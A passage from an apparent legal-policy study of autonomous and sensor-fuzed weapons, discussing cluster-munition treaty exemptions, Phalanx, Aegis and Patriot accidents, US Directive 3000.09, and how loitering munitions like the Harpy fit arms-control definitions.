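Supporters of the paragraph argued that a complete ban could make things worse. Australia said that the targets would remain after a ban, so armies might turn to other weapons that harmed civilians more. Germany thought the purpose was to ban weapons that attack an area and allow those that attack a point. France had just announced that it would withdraw its M26 rockets, which made up more than 80% of its cluster munitions, and it backed Norway's weight limits. So did Sweden and the ICRC, which said a weight limit would stop governments from finding other ways around the limit on numbers.

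The negotiators made three changes before the conference adopted the convention on 30 May. They added the weight limits. They replaced "a point target within a pre-defined area", which Morocco had called too vague, with "a single target object". And where MacKay's draft referred to features that "minimise" area effects and contamination, they changed the verb to "avoid". The ICRC had also suggested that governments review the accuracy of exempt weapons and report on it, but the convention doesn't require reports on these weapons. Canada had reminded delegates that members could amend the treaty by a two-thirds majority if an exempt weapon proved harmful, but without reports members might find it difficult to know whether one had.

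### What happened when armies used them

The combat record of sensor-fuzed submunitions is mixed. In April 2003 US aircraft dropped 16 CBU-105s on Iraqi vehicles, guns and troops along a four-kilometre ridge near Kirkuk. The airman who had called in the attack praised the results and said the bomb had a "zero dud rate". Jenzen-Jones, who is generally favourable to these weapons, says that evidence from actual use clearly contradicts that figure.

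Some of the evidence comes from Yemen, where Human Rights Watch documented a Skeet on the ground near al-Amar in 2015, during a Saudi-led coalition's bombing campaign. A Skeet that worked properly would have fired or destroyed itself in the air. The find shows that a weapon with several layers of safety features can still leave explosives behind, though one photograph can't establish a failure rate. This Skeet may also have failed in a relatively safe way, because Skeets can't arm unless their canister spins and releases them correctly.

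An exempt design has also failed in use. According to the ARES study, the American SADARM shell, which carries two 13.6-kilogram submunitions, meets all five conditions for exemption. US forces fired 108 of the shells in Iraq in 2003 and credited them with destroying 48 vehicles. If each vehicle was destroyed by one submunition, about 22% of the 216 submunitions destroyed a target. The rest should have self-destructed, but Human Rights Watch photographed at least one that had not.

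SMArt and BONUS had not been used in combat when the ARES study appeared in 2021. Ukraine has since fired both at Russian armour, so assessments of them no longer have to rely on test results. A count of duds as careful as the one in Lebanon probably won't be possible until clearance teams can search where the shells landed.

Bomb-disposal experts broadly agree that sensor-fuzed submunitions leave less danger behind than older types. Some who had handled unexploded Skeets told Jenzen-Jones that they were "orders of magnitude safer". But safer submunitions are also easier for armed groups to collect. The Syrian group Jabhat al-Nusra issued a video encouraging its fighters to reuse SPBE submunitions that had failed to fire.

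The ARES study repeats the complaint that the limits on number and weight are largely arbitrary, and credits the electronic mechanisms with reducing the danger. It also warns that armies limited to a few submunitions per shell may fire more shells, with more chances for error. The evidence from Lebanon suggests that the limit on number is more useful than the study implies, because it reduces the damage even when a manufacturer's claims about reliability are wrong. If 10% of submunitions fail, as with the M85, 100 SMArt shells with two submunitions each leave 20 duds, while 100 shells of the Ogre type, with 63 each, leave 630.

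The convention doesn't stop an army from firing hundreds of exempt shells into one area. Price probably does more to prevent that, because the shells are expensive to use in such numbers. A 2002 Pentagon memo put SMArt at $50,000 to $60,000 a shell and BONUS at $25,000 to $35,000.

The lower weight limit is harder to defend. It helps keep weapons that scatter large numbers of tiny submunitions from being exempted, but the limit on numbers already does that. It would also ban a single American canister with four Skeets because the Skeets are slightly too light, although heavier warheads would hardly be safer for anyone nearby.

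### A target object need not be military

Article 2(2)(c) requires a submunition to detect and engage an object, but not to identify the object as military. A submunition that attacked anything warm and about the size of a lorry would meet the condition as long as it attacked one object at a time.

Jenzen-Jones writes that newer sensor-fuzed munitions are better at telling military vehicles from civilian ones, but that older models still in service have only a limited ability to do this. BONUS's laser can reject objects that are too wide or too tall, such as a house, but some civilian vehicles are about as big as a tank. Heat may not distinguish them either, since a bus with its engine running is also hot.

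The negotiators could have set stricter requirements for sensors. The 2006 draft CCW guidance on vehicle mines had recommended sensors that match the signature of the intended target. Nobody proposed anything similar for submunitions in the debate of 26 May. Spain came closest when it asked for a definition of "pre-defined area" to prevent attacks that affect non-military targets, but the phrase was dropped from the final text.

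The omission has a reasonable explanation. The ICRC told the Dublin conference that treaties restrict particular weapons when the general rules of humanitarian law are inadequate for the harm those weapons cause. With cluster munitions, that harm came from explosions over wide areas and from duds. An ordinary artillery shell can't distinguish a tank from a bus either, and the law leaves it to the commander to check what is in the target area. A commander firing BONUS can also judge this better than someone laying a mine, because a BONUS submunition searches for only a few seconds. If a drone has just shown a column of tanks in an open field, the scene is unlikely to change much before the shell arrives.

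The comparison with an ordinary shell fails when the commander is wrong about which vehicles are in the target area. A single shell that lands somewhere in 32,000 square metres will probably miss a civilian bus there, whereas a sensor-fuzed submunition is designed to find it. The better the submunition is at detecting vehicles, the more dangerous it is to civilian ones, unless it can also tell them from military ones. This matters most on roads where refugees and army convoys travel together.

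A rule on identification would have been hard to check. Armies keep their target profiles secret, and after the M85 study few delegations would have trusted a manufacturer's claim that its software could recognise a tank. Even an unverified rule might have been useful, because it would have obliged governments to ask whether a weapon could identify its targets before they bought it.

Article 2(2)(c) also doesn't restrict what kind of object a submunition may look for. SMArt and BONUS look for armoured vehicles, but a manufacturer could build a five-kilogram submunition that detects a person from the air and argue that a person is a "single target object". Opponents could answer that a person is not an object, but the Convention on Cluster Munitions doesn't define the term. The Ottawa Convention wouldn't ban such a submunition, because it isn't placed on the ground.

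## Defence against missiles: Phalanx, Aegis and exemption by role

The cluster munition ban exempts sensor-fuzed shells because of how they find their targets, but governments have been lenient towards weapons that shoot down missiles and aircraft because those weapons are used for defence.

Phalanx and Aegis have been able to fire without a human order since the early 1980s. No treaty has banned, limited or expressly approved them, and only the general law of war governs their use. They are precedents in practice because navies have used them for decades and few governments have objected.

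In a submission to the UN under a resolution of December 2023, the United States explained that its military had written its definition of an autonomous weapon to describe weapons like Aegis and Phalanx, which had been in use "for decades without controversy". It also cited the use of such weapons as confirmation that humanitarian law allows weapons to select and engage targets. But the lack of controversy is weak evidence that governments approved. In 1980 hardly any of them had a reason to object to a gun that shot at missiles over the open sea, and they were not asked about it at any conference.

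### How Phalanx runs an engagement

Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with a search radar and a tracking radar. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it, according to Sari. In automatic mode, an engagement goes like this:

1. The search radar scans the air around the ship.
2. When an echo stands out from the clutter, the system registers a contact and measures its distance, direction and speed.
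3. The computer evaluates the contact. It checks whether the contact is coming closer, whether it could still turn to hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between limits that the crew can set.
4. If the contact passes, the tracking radar follows it and the computer works out where to point the gun.
5. The gun fires up to 75 rounds a second. The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim.
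6. The computer assesses whether the target is still a threat. If it isn't, the gun stops and the search begins again.

The crew decides whether to switch Phalanx on, which mode to use and where to set the limits. In manual mode the gun won't fire until an operator presses a button, while in automatic mode it fires on its own and the operator can only stop it. Phalanx can't query an aircraft's transponder to check whether the aircraft is friendly, so the crew has to keep friendly aircraft out of the way or hold the gun's fire.

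The case for automatic mode rests mostly on how little time there is to respond. A radar 15 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 25 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 84 seconds, and one three times as fast covers it in 28. Phalanx has an effective range of roughly 1.5 kilometres, which leaves five seconds to stop the slower missile and less than two to stop the faster one. An operator who took two seconds to check a screen and press a button would use up 40% of that time against the slower missile and all of it against the faster one.

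### Aegis and the rules its crews load

Aegis works at much longer range than Phalanx. It links a warship's radars, computers and missile launchers, and the US Navy has had it at sea since 1983. Before or during a patrol, the crew enters rules, which the navy calls doctrine statements, for how the system should treat contacts with certain features, such as direction, distance, height, speed and whether they answer a friendly identification signal. A crew might write one rule for fast objects flying just above the waves and a more cautious one for aircraft.

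Each rule also sets how much the computer may do. Scharre (2018), a former Pentagon official who helped write the first US policy on autonomous weapons, describes four settings in *Army of None*.

| Setting | What Aegis does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks contacts and displays them | Chooses a contact and orders the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares a shot at contacts that fit the rule | Decides whether to fire |
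| Auto SM | Automates more of the preparation | Still has to act before a missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | Launches at contacts that fit the rule | Watches, and can stop it |

Only Auto-Special meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. In any mode, the crew can use a key-operated fire inhibit switch to break the circuit to the launchers. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) uses some different names for the modes, including Casualty for a ship whose crew can no longer direct the fighting.

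The rules are a form of targeting in advance. An officer who activates one in Auto-Special has decided that the system should fire a missile at anything with the specified features, but hasn't seen the object that will eventually match. The danger of this setting depends heavily on how narrowly the rule defines those features.

### Where exemption by role appears in writing

Article 2(2)(a) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions excludes any munition "designed exclusively for an air defence role" from the definition of a cluster munition. This exemption doesn't limit the number or weight of the submunitions or require them to self-destruct. Some anti-aircraft missiles release several small warheads to improve the chance of a hit. Britain's Starstreak, for example, releases three explosive darts of about a kilogram each, so it would probably have counted as a cluster munition without the exemption.

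The clause has no bearing on Phalanx, which fires solid rounds, and it doesn't depend on autonomy. An operator guides Starstreak's darts with a laser, but the exclusion would apply equally if they guided themselves. The word "exclusively" makes the exclusion depend on what the weapon was designed to do. Starstreak can also damage light armoured vehicles, and the exclusion applies if soldiers merely discovered this in use, but not if its maker designed it for that purpose as well.

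The United States has written the fullest exemption by role, though as national policy rather than a treaty. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank doesn't. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that let a person end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

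Under these definitions, Phalanx is autonomous in automatic mode, because its settings describe a class of objects and no person selects the particular missile it shoots at.

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a similar panel has to approve it again before it enters service. The directive waives this senior review for operator-supervised weapons that meet all of these conditions:

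- They select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people.
- They are for local defence.
- They intercept attacks that are "time-critical" or that come in overwhelming numbers.
- They protect installations or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people in them.

A crewed aircraft presumably counts as materiel, since Aegis and Patriot exist partly to shoot such aircraft down.

A weapon that meets the conditions skips the senior review but still needs ordinary testing and a legal review. The exemption therefore does much less than the one in the cluster munition treaty, which takes a weapon out of a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones, and asked the Pentagon to limit the waivers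 it allows for urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover mines.

The 2023 exemption is wider than the original. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covered only the static defence of manned installations and the onboard defence of manned platforms. The 2023 text adds "networked" defence, in which the weapon may be located away from what it protects. A separate new clause covers the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles and vessels. The original leniency was justified partly because a crew's lives were at stake and the same crew was on hand to switch the weapon off, but an uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to protect or to switch the weapon off.

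The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the last revision to January 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

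CSIS wants the new definition to cover the software that assigns targets as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. That would be less new than it sounds, because Aegis software has always matched each detected object to a rule, and the missile has acted on the result.

### The reasons for leniency

Speed is the main reason for exempting missile defences. The United States says that a machine can hit incoming projectiles with "much greater speed and accuracy" than a human gunner. Sari adds that navies and armies have so far used such systems mainly against targets that are military by nature, such as missiles and warplanes, and in places with few civilians. The Pentagon also assumes, in its category of operator-supervised weapons, that a person can stop the weapon when it goes wrong.

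All of this is reasonable as a description of a missile attack on a warship in mid-ocean. The accidents mostly happened in other conditions.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

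Aegis tracked the aircraft, and its recordings show it climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet and sending a civilian transponder code. The crew told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter, descending and picking up speed. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who investigated for the US military, found that one operator had probably picked up a military code from a different aircraft at the airport. The cruiser broadcast warnings and got no answer. The captain then authorised the launch himself, about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat.

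Fogarty's report concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It put much of the blame on stress and on what it called "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The design was still open to criticism, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude and he depended on what his crew called out.

The Vincennes case, which opponents of autonomous weapons often cite, is poor evidence against automatic firing. A rule written for sea-skimming missiles, say for objects below 100 metres and faster than 500 knots, would have excluded the airliner on both counts. The case is much better evidence that a human decision isn't a safeguard if the person deciding misunderstands the situation.

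The crew also had in mind the frigate Stark, which two Iraqi missiles had hit in the Gulf fourteen months earlier, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's crew had left its Phalanx on standby.

### Phalanx hits a battleship and an ally's bomber

On 25 February 1991 Iraq fired missiles at allied ships off Kuwait. The US battleship Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. The frigate Jarrett, two to three miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic mode. According to a later Pentagon report on depleted uranium in the Gulf War, the gun fixed on the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri. The report records no injuries.

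In this case people chose the mode, and the machine did everything else, from detecting the chaff to opening fire. Chaff drifts at about the speed of the wind, so the speed limits should have ruled it out as a target, and the Pentagon's short account doesn't explain why they didn't. Phalanx also doesn't check what is behind a target when evaluating it, whereas a gunner looking along the barrel might have noticed the battleship there.

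On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 bomber was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri to shoot at. The ship's Phalanx locked on to the bomber and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was clear of the gun's reach.

The officer who decided when to fire presumably meant Phalanx to hit the towed target, but the system selected what to shoot at, and the bomber also met its criteria. Weapons that engage a class of targets generally have this problem, because the operator's intention doesn't affect what they select unless someone has turned it into a setting.

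### Patriot shoots down allied aircraft, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires from trucks. Its crews can let it engage automatically or can approve each launch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men on board. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The aircraft didn't answer the identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to act, believed they were the target, and fired.

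The British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq. The battery was also operating without its full communications equipment, which might have let others warn the crew. The board noted that the crew's training had focused on generic threats and had done little to teach them to recognise false alarms. A human formally made this decision, but had one minute to question the machine's classification.

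On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had wrongly reported a ballistic missile. By Scharre's account, the people involved did not intend to fire. A commander told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", meaning only that it should prepare. But the system was in automatic firing mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to launch two missiles.

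The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust it. This approach would have suited heavy missile attacks in a war with the Soviet Union, but Iraq fired few missiles and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control.

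During the campaign, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of its targets were on its own side. Measured against sorties, it shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flown. A designer would probably quote the second figure, but the first matters more to an operator deciding whether to fire, because it indicates how far to trust the system once it has identified a target.

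Friendly fire remains a concern. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived. In June 2026 Senator Gallego's office published questions to the defense secretary, including how the updated directive would prevent autonomous systems from firing on US troops.

### How the reasons hold up

Speed is a strong argument for automating defence against missiles and a much weaker one for aircraft. In January 2024 the US destroyer Gravely fired its Phalanx at a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile, and no crew could have done that by hand. But the captain of the Vincennes had minutes to decide, and the Yūgiri was not under attack.

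Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature only partly guards against mistakes. That limit would have protected the airliner if the crew had identified it correctly, but not the A-6, the Tornado or the F/A-18, which were friendly military aircraft. The ICRC's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature is meant to protect civilians and wouldn't reduce friendly fire.

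The claim about civilians depends on where the weapon is. Since about 2005, the US Army has used a land version of Phalanx to shoot at rockets and mortar shells aimed at its bases in Iraq, some of which are next to homes. It fires rounds that self-destruct in the air so that those that miss don't fall on people.

Supervision is the weakest of the reasons. A Phalanx burst may be over before an operator has understood what the gun is shooting at, so on the Jarrett the ability to intervene was of little use. Patriot operators had a minute to override the system, but their training and their screens gave them no good reason to. Supervision is more useful before an engagement than during one, because beforehand a crew can still narrow a rule or switch to manual if friendly aircraft are nearby.

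### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that air defence has already changed what governments regard as adequate control over weapons. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems and studied several disasters, including the Vincennes and Patriot cases, the airliner shot down by a Buk missile over Ukraine in 2014, and the airliner shot down by Iranian Tor missiles near Tehran in 2020.

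Bode and Watts argue that operators can control a missile-defence system only if they understand how it selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the surrounding situation, and have the time and confidence to question its output. As militaries automated more functions, operators went from actively controlling these systems to mostly watching them. Their remaining task is small, but nobody can do it well because they have only seconds to catch a fast machine's rare mistakes. Governments have accepted this arrangement for decades with little discussion, so it has become the standard, and Bode and Watts fear that it will spread to other autonomous weapons.

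The United States takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that automation can carry out a commander's intentions better than manual operation, and that taking over basic tasks frees people to think about the wider situation. It also distinguishes control from judgement, saying that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the system recommends has full control but exercises "little, if any, judgment". It concludes that less human involvement is more appropriate in some cases, and cites Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as examples.

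The two sides agree more than they seem to, since the American submission and Bode and Watts both describe an operator who pushes the button by reflex. But Bode and Watts want to remedy this by giving people a real part in each targeting decision, while the United States relies on testing, training and well-chosen settings.

The record partly supports each of them. Patriot fits Bode and Watts's account closely, including operators who had learned to trust the system. The Vincennes fits it less well, because the crew erred even though the system's data were correct. Bode and Watts's cases are also disasters, which can't show how often automation prevented one. The Stark shows that leaving a weapon on standby can also be dangerous.

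Bode and Watts have the stronger argument on the narrower claim about precedent. A government that cites decades of uncontroversial use as evidence of what the law allows is treating practice as a standard, which is what they warned about. "Without controversy" is also hard to reconcile with a board of inquiry, a Defense Science Board review and 290 deaths on an airliner, though most of the controversy was about particular accidents and not about whether such weapons should exist.

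### Whether Phalanx selects its targets

Britain, whose navy uses Phalanx, instead argued in its 2018 statement to the GGE that the gun is not autonomous, because it does not select targets by its own reasoning. It did not argue that Phalanx deserves an exemption because it is defensive.

This makes some sense. Sari argues that people do part of the selecting even with a truly autonomous weapon, because they choose the category of target and the criteria. If setting the parameters counts as selecting the target, the gun only finds targets that someone has already chosen.

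The same reasoning would exempt almost every weapon. A Harpy's operators also choose which radars it may attack, and whoever programs a POM-3 mine chooses footsteps as its trigger. British military doctrine of the time reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". No weapon then in service could do this, and the definition made it easy for Britain to promise not to develop autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee complained in April 2018 that the definition was clearly out of step with those of most other governments.

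Under the American test, the same gun counts as autonomous. The United States told the UN that a definition shouldn't depend on how sophisticated a machine's reasoning is, just as the law of war doesn't depend on whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel. It said the test should be whether people rely on the machine to select and engage targets. Two close allies have therefore classified the same weapon differently, and neither proposed to give it up. The American test is more useful, because an inspector can see whether an operator picked the target but can't easily see whether a computer understood an intention. It also fits the case of several missiles arriving at once, when Phalanx selects by itself which one to shoot first.

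### When the same launcher can attack

Humanitarian law does not exempt defensive weapons. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out most of the rules on targeting, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Firing a missile to protect a ship is therefore an attack, and the commander owes civilians the same precautions as in an offensive strike.

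Whether a weapon is defensive also depends more on the situation than on the weapon itself. The captain of the Vincennes believed he was firing in self-defence, but the cruiser had entered Iranian waters while pursuing gunboats, as the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later acknowledged. A Phalanx still performs local defence when its ship is part of an invasion fleet.

The equipment is also hard to sort into defensive and offensive. US warships carry air-defence missiles and Tomahawk land-attack cruise missiles in the same Mark 41 launch cells. The SM-6, built to shoot down aircraft and missiles, sank a decommissioned American frigate in a 2016 test. Later versions of Phalanx have a camera and a mode for shooting at small crewed boats. Russia has fired S-300 air-defence missiles at Ukrainian cities.

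Negotiators met this problem in the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. The treaty exempted ballistic missiles "developed and tested solely" to intercept objects that are not on the ground. The exemption worked tolerably well for missiles, because each side could watch the other's tests, but launchers were harder to classify by role. When the United States installed Mark 41 launchers on land in Romania as part of a missile-defence site, Russia complained that they could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States answered that the site lacked the software and equipment to do so. In August 2019, about two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a cruise missile from a Mark 41 launcher on land.

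Drafters have two ways to tighten a test of role. They can require that a weapon have no other purpose, as the cluster munition treaty does with "exclusively", but that would exclude Aegis and probably the newer Phalanx, the weapons governments most want to keep. Or they can tie the exemption to use, as the US directive does by forbidding commanders to use a weapon outside its exempt role without fresh approval. A Phalanx would then lose its exemption if a commander used it to hunt boats instead of guarding a ship. This second approach works only if someone checks how the weapon is used, which a foreign government can't do.

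A treaty could also drop the word "defensive" and exempt automatic fire at objects with nobody on board, such as missiles, shells and drones. That would keep the best-supported part of the argument, since speed matters most against missiles and destroying one kills nobody on board. But it would not have saved the airmen killed in 2003, because Patriot had classified both of their aircraft as missiles.

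## Loitering munitions and definitions based on the type of vehicle

Loitering munitions are mostly used for attack, so the arguments against restricting Phalanx and Aegis have little relevance to them. Even so, few legal limits apply specifically to loitering munitions. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions do not cover them, and agreements that classify weapons by type of vehicle have put similar weapons into different categories.

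### Why the older treaties miss them

A loitering munition flies and usually carries a single warhead, so it is neither a landmine nor a cluster munition.

A missile that released a dozen small loitering munitions would probably count as a cluster munition and fall under the ban. The ban would not apply if an aircraft released the same dozen from a dispenser and flew home, because the convention's rule on aircraft dispensers covers only bomblets that are "not self-propelled".

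Loitering munitions also fit poorly into the usual categories of missile and drone. They destroy themselves when they strike, as missiles do, but they can stay over an area while they or their operators look for a target. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, point out that operators may not know at launch when or where the attack will happen, and that they can often call it off. Few missiles can wait like this. Britain's now-retired ALARM was an exception. If its target radar switched off, it could climb, open a parachute and drift down until the radar came back on.

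Small loitering munitions are cheap enough for infantry units to use. Bode and Watts cite estimates of $6,000 to about $50,000 for the American Switchblade 300, compared with roughly $140,000 for a Hellfire missile and $32 million for some versions of the Reaper, a drone that carries Hellfires.

### A Harpy from launch to strike

Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars, and its maker has sold versions to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. An attack goes like this:

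1. Before launch, the operators load a library of radar signatures and set a search area. The Harpy flies there by a programmed route or by GPS.
2. It circles over the area and listens for radar signals in set frequency bands.
3. When it picks up a signal, it compares the signal with the library.
4. If the two match, it dives at the source. Nobody has to approve the attack.
5. If the radar switches off before impact, the Harpy can break off and go back to circling.

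The operators do not need to know whether there is a radar in the area, or where it is. The manufacturer gives an endurance of nine hours. Another account, which Sari cites, gives two and a half hours of searching and a range of more than 300 miles. The figures may be for different versions.

The Harpy's target profile is more dependable than most. Sari notes that the signal it detects is what makes the object a hostile radar, whereas a weapon that recognises vehicles by shape relies on an indirect clue. But the Harpy has no camera and its seeker registers only radar signals, so it can't detect a school next to the radar.

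It is unclear whether any army has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode. The weapon is famous in this debate more for its design than for any known attack.

### One radar or any radar

Pilots typically fire the American HARM, an anti-radiation missile, at a particular radar they have already detected. In *Army of None*, Scharre puts its flight time at about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can search for more than 30 times as long by the lower of its two endurance figures, and 120 times as long by the higher.

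The Israeli company that makes the Harpy presented the Harop in 2009. Like the Harpy, the Harop flies itself to a waiting area, but it has a camera and a two-way data link, and the company advertises it as a weapon with a human in the loop. Bode and Watts find four points at which the operator can control the Harop: setting the area, redirecting the aircraft in flight, inspecting the target on video before authorising the attack, and calling the attack off. After an aborted attack, the operator can try again with the same aircraft.

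The Harop's operator therefore picks a specific target, as a HARM pilot does, but only after launch. The Harpy's operators pick only a target class. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), users of autonomous weapons decide to use force earlier than users of other weapons do, based on assumptions about what the area will be like later, so they may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, where or when.

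Lawyers disagree about how this affects the duty to verify a target. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that operators must complete the check before launch. Sari argues that they can't, because the duty concerns the specific object attacked, and nobody knows which object that is until the weapon has found it. The same applies to weighing expected harm to civilians. Sari's reasoning is persuasive for a search that lasts hours over a large area. It matters less for a small area that the operators have just inspected, because they may already know everything the weapon could find there.

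### How a wider search turns homing into selection

Some missiles lock on to a target before launch. Others lock on in flight, once they are within sensor range, so a missile fired at one vehicle may lock on to another.

The size of the search area largely determines how likely a missile is to find a target other than the one its crew intended. Suppose that a crew wants to hit a particular tank, that its missile will attack any tank of that type, and that other tanks of the type are scattered at random, on average one to every five square kilometres. If the missile searches a circle 200 metres across around the intended tank, the chance that the circle contains another one is about 0.6%, so for practical purposes the crew has chosen the target. If the same missile, with the same sensor and target profile, searches a square ten kilometres on each side, the square will contain about 20 others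 on average, and the crew has chosen only a type of tank.

Time has a similar effect. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of its last known position after five minutes. To cover everywhere the tank could be, the missile has to search nearly 20 square kilometres, which would contain about four other tanks. If the flight is long or the sighting is old, an attack meant for one tank can therefore become an attack on a class of tanks.

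The United States told the GGE in 2025 that operators generally fire lock-on-after-launch missiles when they expect them to find and lock on to the intended target. That makes the operator's expectation the test, which is sensible when the search area is small but hard for anyone else to check. Crootof objected to the same approach in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which classed these missiles as semi-autonomous. She quoted the physicist Mark Gubrud, who called it "a loophole The Terminator could walk through".

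Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile is hard to classify. It compares radar returns with a stored signature, ignores those that do not match and keeps searching until one does. Crootof could not tell from public information whether crews set it to look for a specific target or for any object with certain characteristics. She considers it autonomous in the second case.

A clearer example is the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which the US Navy had in the 1980s and withdrew in the 1990s. It could fly to an area where the launching crew expected a Soviet warship and search for one in a set pattern. It did much the same job as a loitering munition, which is a problem for any rule that relies on the difference between loitering munitions and cruise missiles.

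### Cruise missiles under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that sustains flight through the use of aerodynamic lift" over most of its path. The ban applied if the vehicle delivered a weapon, whether nuclear or conventional, regardless of how it found its target.

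This definition made sense in 1987. The two governments wanted to remove a class of nuclear missiles from Europe. Because inspectors could not easily tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one, a broad definition left less room for cheating.

Armed drones later fitted the same definition. Russia complained that the American Predator and Reaper were unmanned, flew on wings, delivered weapons and had ranges that the treaty banned. The United States replied that a drone, unlike a missile, returns from its flight, carries weapons instead of being one, and takes off and lands like other aircraft instead of needing a launcher.

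The American reply was reasonable for the Reaper, but the treaty's definition did not mention any of these differences. By the same criteria, loitering munitions are closer to missiles than to aircraft. A Harpy launches from a truck, has a built-in warhead and does not return from an attack. With a range of 500 kilometres or more, it would have met the definition even on the American reading, although Israel was never a party to the treaty. Some newer loitering munitions can land if they find nothing to attack, and their makers could have argued that this made them aircraft.

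The treaty ended in 2019, before this became a serious problem. Russia has since fired thousands of Iranian-designed Shahed-136 drones at Ukraine. The treaty would have banned them because they take off from the ground, fly one way and can travel more than 1,000 kilometres. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates that someone has entered and does not select targets.

### Range and payload in the Missile Technology Control Regime

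Seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It is an informal arrangement on exports and does not restrict what its members, now 35, build or use.

The strictest category covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. Members have agreed to a strong presumption against exporting them. A looser category includes unmanned aircraft that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller load, and governments decide on those exports case by case.

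The Missile Technology Control Regime counted unmanned aircraft as missiles because, in 1987, its founding members saw large ones as a possible way to deliver a nuclear bomb. The Reaper therefore fell into the strictest category alongside ballistic missiles, although it is slow and easy to shoot down. The Harpy carries only a few tens of kilograms of explosive, so it falls into the looser category at most.

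American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to China, which was exporting armed drones and is not a member of the regime. The United States could not persuade the other members to change the rules. In July 2020 it announced it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged in the looser category. In September 2025 it went further and said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed military aircraft. Both changes were American reinterpretations of the regime, whose text stayed the same.

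The regime did little to settle the best-known dispute over the Harpy. In 2004 and 2005, the United States objected when Israel serviced or upgraded Harpies it had sold to China. Washington relied on its influence over Israel because the weapon's payload was well below the regime's limit.

### Two categories in the UN Register

The UN created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after Iraq's large arms purchases and its invasion of Kuwait. Governments voluntarily report their imports and exports of major weapons each year so that others can notice a dangerous build-up, but the Register sets no limits on weapons.

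The missile category of the UN Register of Conventional Arms includes remotely piloted vehicles that work like missiles and have a range of at least 25 kilometres. Reusable armed drones had no obvious category until 2016, when a group of government experts recommended adding unmanned combat aircraft to the combat aircraft category. The Harpy fits the missile category. The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with a range of ten kilometres, probably fits neither category, because its range is too short for the missile category and it has no fixed wings.

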